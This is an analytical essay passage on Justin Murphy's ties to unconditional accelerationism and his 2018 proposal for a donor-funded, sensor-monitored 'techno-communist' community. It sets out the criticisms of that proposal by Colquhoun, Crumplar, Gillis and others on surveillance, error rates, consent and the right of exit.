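Murphy comes closest to adopting the U/Acc label in "Atomization and Liberation". He describes "full accelerationism, unconditional on any normative ideological preference or purpose" and says it produces "no determinate political praxis". He adds that the true heirs of the revolutionary tradition will join it by "becoming politically unconditional". Colquhoun's *U/Acc Primer* uses "unconditional" in much the same way.

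Murphy took an unconditional position himself, as well as covering the topic on his podcast. But he never calls himself U/Acc in the essay, and the name he proposes, CAIC, includes communism. He says such realizations led him to quit "all the little doomed left-wing groups", but insists that this didn't mean agreeing with capitalism.

Murphy's footnotes show his debt to Land, and the first cites "The Atomization Trap". He also borrows "Cathedral", Yarvin's word for the progressive consensus of universities and the press. He cites neither Garton nor Berger, though both had used the unconditional label before he wrote. Synthetic Zero had introduced Garton as an advocate of "Unconditional Accelerationism" on 29 April 2017, and Murphy was answering an article from June. He knew of Berger by July 2018, when Berger came up on Parallax Views. He may have learned from both writers, but all three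 drew on Land and Deleuze, which could explain the resemblance just as well.

Murphy's documented link to Vast Abrupt is that it published the transcript of his interview with Land, which doesn't show that its writers influenced him. He also knew Colquhoun well enough to have him on Other Life in September 2019, although they discussed the ethics of shoplifting from self-checkout machines.

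## Murphy's 2018 plan for a monitored communist community and its critics

On 22 September 2018 Murphy gave a talk, "Reality Patchwork and Neo-Feudal Techno-Communism", at a patchwork workshop in Prague that the Diffractions Collective helped to organise. He described his idea of communism much more concretely than he had in "Atomization and Liberation". He proposed a community in which the rich would support everyone else and sensors would check that people told the truth.

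### Patchwork and exit

In his 2008 patchwork proposal, Yarvin wanted a joint-stock company to govern each mini-country "without regard to the residents' opinions". Residents who disliked their government would move. Yarvin summed this up as all "exit" and no "voice". Smith and Burrows (2021), in *Software, Sovereignty and the Post-Neoliberal Politics of Exit*, connect Land's interest in these terms with the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished them in 1970. An unhappy customer can complain to a shop's manager, which is voice, or go to another shop, which is exit. Land prefers exit because he thinks democracy replaces quick market signals with slow ones that must pass through a central forum.

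The design works only if people can leave. In Xenogothic's *patchwork qa* (2018), Colquhoun said that how to guarantee this was perhaps the "knottiest" question about patchwork. He thought moving between patches should be as easy as moving between cities is now. But a sovereign patch, unlike a city such as London, could turn newcomers away, so a right to leave would be little use to someone whom no other patch would admit.

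### An income in return for respect

Murphy bases his plan on the belief that rich people want genuine respect and a sense of belonging but can't buy them. He supposes that they don't enjoy hiding money in Swiss bank accounts or feeling that everyone resents them. He thinks they would choose to live in a community, and pay for it, if it could guarantee them respect for their talents and work and ensure that the poor wouldn't try to take everything they owned.

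Xenogothic reproduces the central part of the talk, in which Murphy describes how the bargain would work. The rich members, whom he calls aristocrat producers, give each poorer resident a fixed monthly sum, enough for a dignified life. The poorer residents don't have to work for it, but they promise not to lie about the donors or plot to take their money. The whole group agrees on what level of honesty is satisfactory.

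Sensors would then monitor everyone. Murphy suggested recording all speech through devices like Amazon's Alexa and measuring skin conductance at the wrist. Software would compare each statement with a "database of truth", estimate the probability that it was false, and report it to the community if that probability was above 95%. A resident who collected an agreed number of breaches would lose the income. Smart contracts, blockchain programs that carry out agreements automatically, would enforce all this without a judge or a police force. Murphy conceded that it sounded "a little authoritarian" and asked the audience to stick with him.

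Murphy called this arrangement noblesse oblige, the feudal duty of nobles to be generous, and also saw it as a way to create Rousseau's General Will. In a follow-up post, "Aristocracy and Communism", he argued that communism can work only if a group accurately judges who is better or worse at different things, including ethical conduct. He expected left-wing activists to find this "intolerably fishy".

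Murphy says that communism has failed in the past because of lying, since both rich and poor can promise one thing and do another. As an invented example, suppose a donor offers a resident a monthly income in return for a promise of respect. The income costs the donor 10 and is worth 10 to the resident, the respect is worth 15 to the donor, and keeping the promise reduces the resident's gain by 3. If both keep their word, the donor gains 5 and the resident gains 7. But a resident who takes the money and breaks the promise gains 10, so a donor who expects this won't pay, and neither gains anything.

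Monitoring can make the bargain work, but only if the software distinguishes well enough between residents who keep the promise and those who break it. If residents lose the income whenever they are caught breaking the promise, they are better off keeping their word as long as the chance of getting caught is above 30%. If the system also punishes honest residents by mistake, the chance of catching someone who breaks the promise must be at least 30 percentage points higher than the chance of punishing someone who keeps it.

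### Who punched whom

Murphy gives the example of a resident who falsely says of a donor, "He totally punched me the other day". The system is supposed to detect this lie by checking the database of truth, which "could be Wikipedia or whatever". Wikipedia couldn't expose the lie, because encyclopedias don't record whether one member of a commune punched another.

The only database that could help is the community's own archive of recordings. Software would have to find every meeting between the two people and confirm that neither hit the other. Microphones might pick up a shout but miss a quiet punch. Skin conductance rises when a person is agitated, whether by a punch, an argument or a fright. Cameras would help, but they would have to cover every room.

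The reverse case, in which the donor did punch the resident but the microphones missed it, is worse. The archive has no record of the punch, and if the software treats that as evidence against the claim, the victim gets a mark for lying. If it doesn't, anyone can lie about what happened out of range. A blockchain can't fix this, because it makes a record hard to alter but doesn't check whether the record was true when it was made. Somebody also has to maintain the sensors and the archive, and the donors, who pay for everything, would have an obvious interest in choosing that person.

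Murphy meant the 95% threshold as a precaution, so that the system would report only lies it could strongly confirm. It would still make many mistakes. If the system were well calibrated, 5% of the statements it flagged at exactly 95% would be true. In a community of 100 people with 100 such flags a day, it would make five wrong reports a day, or about 18 a year for each resident. The real error rate would be lower if many flagged statements scored above 95%, as is likely. But it could also be higher, because a system that is well calibrated on capital cities and football results might be very unreliable on private quarrels.

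A false statement also isn't necessarily a lie. People misremember, exaggerate and repeat what others told them, and checking a statement against a database doesn't reveal what the speaker believed. Murphy treats false statements as lies when he says that the threshold would catch "only lies".

Even perfect software might not give the donors what they want. They are supposed to want genuine respect, but a resident whose rent depends on being respectful has a reason to fake it. Murphy could reply that fake praise is also a lie, so compliments would mean something in a community without lying. The idea is appealing, but no database records whether a resident who says "I admire you" means it.

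Murphy later discussed the plan with Dave Hoover, a software engineer who develops smart contracts for the Ethereum blockchain. In the notes to their conversation on Other Life, Murphy wrote that Hoover had given him a better understanding of the potential and limits of smart contracts.

### The charge of fascism

The reaction was quick and mostly hostile. In "The Spectre of Patchwork", published on Xenogothic within days of the workshop, Colquhoun described the proposed community as a mixture of "Market Stalinism and Randianism" (after the novelist Ayn Rand) and as what people already have, "but worse". He also quoted the blogger Mike Crumplar, who called Murphy's hierarchies "distinctly fascist, rather than simply conservative". Crumplar argued that a conservative defends a particular tradition, whereas Murphy's project attached itself to any movement that was going viral, whether or not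 those movements were compatible.

Crumplar also used the word "microfascism", Deleuze and Guattari's term for authoritarian impulses that run through ordinary capitalist society, as opposed to the regimes of Mussolini and Hitler. The charge has some force in that sense, but "fascism" in the ordinary sense doesn't fit well, since the plan includes no nation to glorify and no conquest. "Totalitarian" would be more accurate for a community that records every conversation, although its members would have agreed to join.

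Murphy relied on that agreement in his defence. On the page for the recording at Other Life (2018), he described his thesis as the "rigorous (voluntary) enforcement of honesty" and said the criticism had led him to write a short clarification, "Fascism Over Yourself Is Called Autonomy". The title suggests that people govern themselves when they impose on themselves a rule that would be tyranny if someone else imposed it.

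This is partly right. A gambler who asks a casino to ban him uses an outside force to carry out his own decision, and few people would call the casino fascist. But the gambler doesn't depend on the casino for food. A poor resident of Murphy's patch who came to hate the microphones could escape them only by giving up the income, while the donors could leave and still be rich. Children born there would never have agreed to anything. The word "yourself" also obscures that other people do the listening and stop the payments.

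Colquhoun gave his fullest criticism five days after the talk, in Xenogothic's *The Importance of the Unavowable in Community* (2018). He and Murphy had seemed to agree when they discussed communism on Murphy's YouTube channel, and he wanted to know where they differed. He took from Georges Bataille the idea that nobody can fully know another person's inner experience. Colquhoun argued that this gap makes community possible and that politics should begin by accepting it. Murphy treats the gap as a fault to repair with data, an approach Colquhoun called "applying statistical solutions to ontological questions". He then applied the writer Maurice Blanchot's warning that the dream of a humanity wholly transparent to itself is the origin of the "sickest totalitarianism".

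This explains well what would be unpleasant about living in such a place. Friends leave a lot unsaid, and many friendships wouldn't survive a full transcript. It is less convincing as an argument that the plan is confused, because people already check one another's statements in courts, audits and contracts without claiming to know anyone's inner life. Crumplar attacks the plan for its hierarchy, while Colquhoun says that it rests on "absolute equality". Colquhoun's description is hard to accept because the plan includes aristocrats, although everyone in the patch would have the same guarantee of a dignified life.

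In October 2018, after Murphy had put a transcript online, Colquhoun returned to the subject on Xenogothic. He quoted the passage on sensors and smart contracts and said he still thought it had angered people, and "rightly so". He had just watched *The Circle*, a film in which a technology company employee agrees to broadcast her whole life, and thought it was Murphy's patch "acted out on screen". The company in the film wants everyone in the world to take part, whereas Murphy's patch would take only volunteers, a difference that matters to him. But the film does show how employers and friends can make it very hard to refuse something that is formally voluntary.

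### Colquhoun's defence of exit

Colquhoun disliked Murphy's patch but didn't give up on patchwork. He had already defended it against the anarchist writer William Gillis in Xenogothic's *The Ethics of Exit*. Gillis criticized patchwork in general, and the tweets Colquhoun quotes predate the Prague talk and don't mention Murphy.

Gillis called patchwork a name that Marxists who read Land use for "national anarchism", which he considers deeply fascist. He argued that freedom depends on how many connections and options people have across the whole world, so breaking the world into tribes doesn't produce it. He also argued that splitting up has never solved conflict. His slogan was "Ethics, not exit". Another Twitter user objected that this was the wrong message for queer teenagers in abusive homes, who can't reform their families but can get out. Gillis answered that he had never denied that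 escape can be a good strategy, but that a right of exit can't replace an actual ethics.

Colquhoun sided with the objector. He pointed out that people who enter queer spaces don't leave society, and often go there for safety or solidarity. He blamed much of the violence around breakaway communities on states that refuse to let them go, citing the siege at Waco and the Spanish response to Catalonia's independence vote. He wanted a right of exit that goes "all the way down", from the nation to the group and even the self.

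Gillis's clarified point still holds. A teenager's escape is good because of what was happening at home, so the judgement relies on an ethics that the right of exit doesn't supply. The same right would let a landlord escape a fair tax. Still, Colquhoun's principle of exit all the way down is a useful test of Murphy's plan. It would let a resident turn off the microphone without losing the means to live. Murphy's contract rules this out because it relies on the loss of income as its penalty.

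Smith and Burrows raise a related worry about Urbit, the software network that Yarvin began in 2002. Urbit users who dislike the operator above them may move to another, but they "must belong somewhere", and the company behind Urbit and its employees owned about half of the 256 top-level addresses. Smith and Burrows ask what choices people who own none of this property would have, and the same question applies to residents of Murphy's proposed community who own none of the sensors.

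They don't put it to Murphy, however, so it would be a mistake to cite them as critics of the 2018 plan. They mention him only in passing, borrowing a label from the title of *Based Deleuze* to describe Land's position and linking in a note to a video of Yarvin at the book's release party. They write about the neoreaction that Yarvin, Land, Thiel and the seasteading promoter Patri Friedman developed, and call it fascism "on any definition".

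### Can better technology save a commune?

A month before Prague, a Synthetic Zero reader called Dirk had raised a more practical doubt in the comments under Murphy's August livestream. He wrote that communes hadn't failed for reasons "that could be solved by better tech or information", and that hoping otherwise was "solutionism at its worst". He thought people would need a new way to manage their desires and cognitive biases, which nobody had achieved at any scale. He also doubted that a community could cut itself off, since even a city can't easily get its food, power or water locally.

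The host of Synthetic Zero replied that people had re-engineered desires before, through religion, armies, nationalism and marketing, and that societies had existed without global capitalism. He agreed that anyone designing a community should first catalogue how earlier ones had failed. Dirk then asked how such a group would decide whose interests came first, and whether money would give some members more influence.

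Dirk's questions count against the later plan even if its technology works perfectly. Murphy thinks communism fails because people lie, but two honest residents can still disagree about how large the income should be or who looks after the children, and lie detection would only show that both are sincere. Murphy could answer that trust makes such disputes easier to settle, which is probably true. How much it would help depends on why communes have broken up, and he offers no evidence that lying was the main cause.

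Synthetic Zero, the host, remained friendly, calling the presentations by Murphy and Colquhoun "stimulating" in its *October WYRDPATCH WORKSHOP* (2018). According to the Diffractions Collective, a speaker at the second workshop used Murphy's phrase that a patch must be "empirically well-calibrated with reality" to argue for designs that suit local people and resources.

### Leaving a system and steering it

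Murphy's plan to design a society may seem odd, since he thought nobody could redirect capitalism. Colquhoun, who spoke at the same workshop over Skype, drew a stricter conclusion. Writing as Xenogoth in *The Wyrd Sisters Bring Death to Leviathan*, he presented U/Acc as a theory of time and held that there can be no accelerationist praxis. He was interested in patchwork as a process of fragmentation, and wrote afterwards that he had no interest in any one patch and wasn't going to pitch one.

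Murphy's position is still consistent, because leaving a system isn't the same as directing it. Berger had listed exit among the actions that anti-praxis permits, and a few hundred people who share money and record each other's conversations would barely affect the worldwide growth of capital and technology. They would also still depend on that growth for their donors' money.

The plan is less consistent with other things Murphy had written. In "Atomization and Liberation" he wanted to break up the single self that capitalism's legal order requires, but the smart contract would work only if each resident were one accountable person whose statements stayed consistent from day to day. He had also advised people not to restructure anything too complex for them to process, and a community's entire conversation is surely too complex.

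Murphy recommended the method to leftists as a "potentially scalable" solution to the problems of communism. A single patch is an exit, but if the left adopted the method everywhere to replace capitalism, it would be carrying out the programme of left accelerationism.
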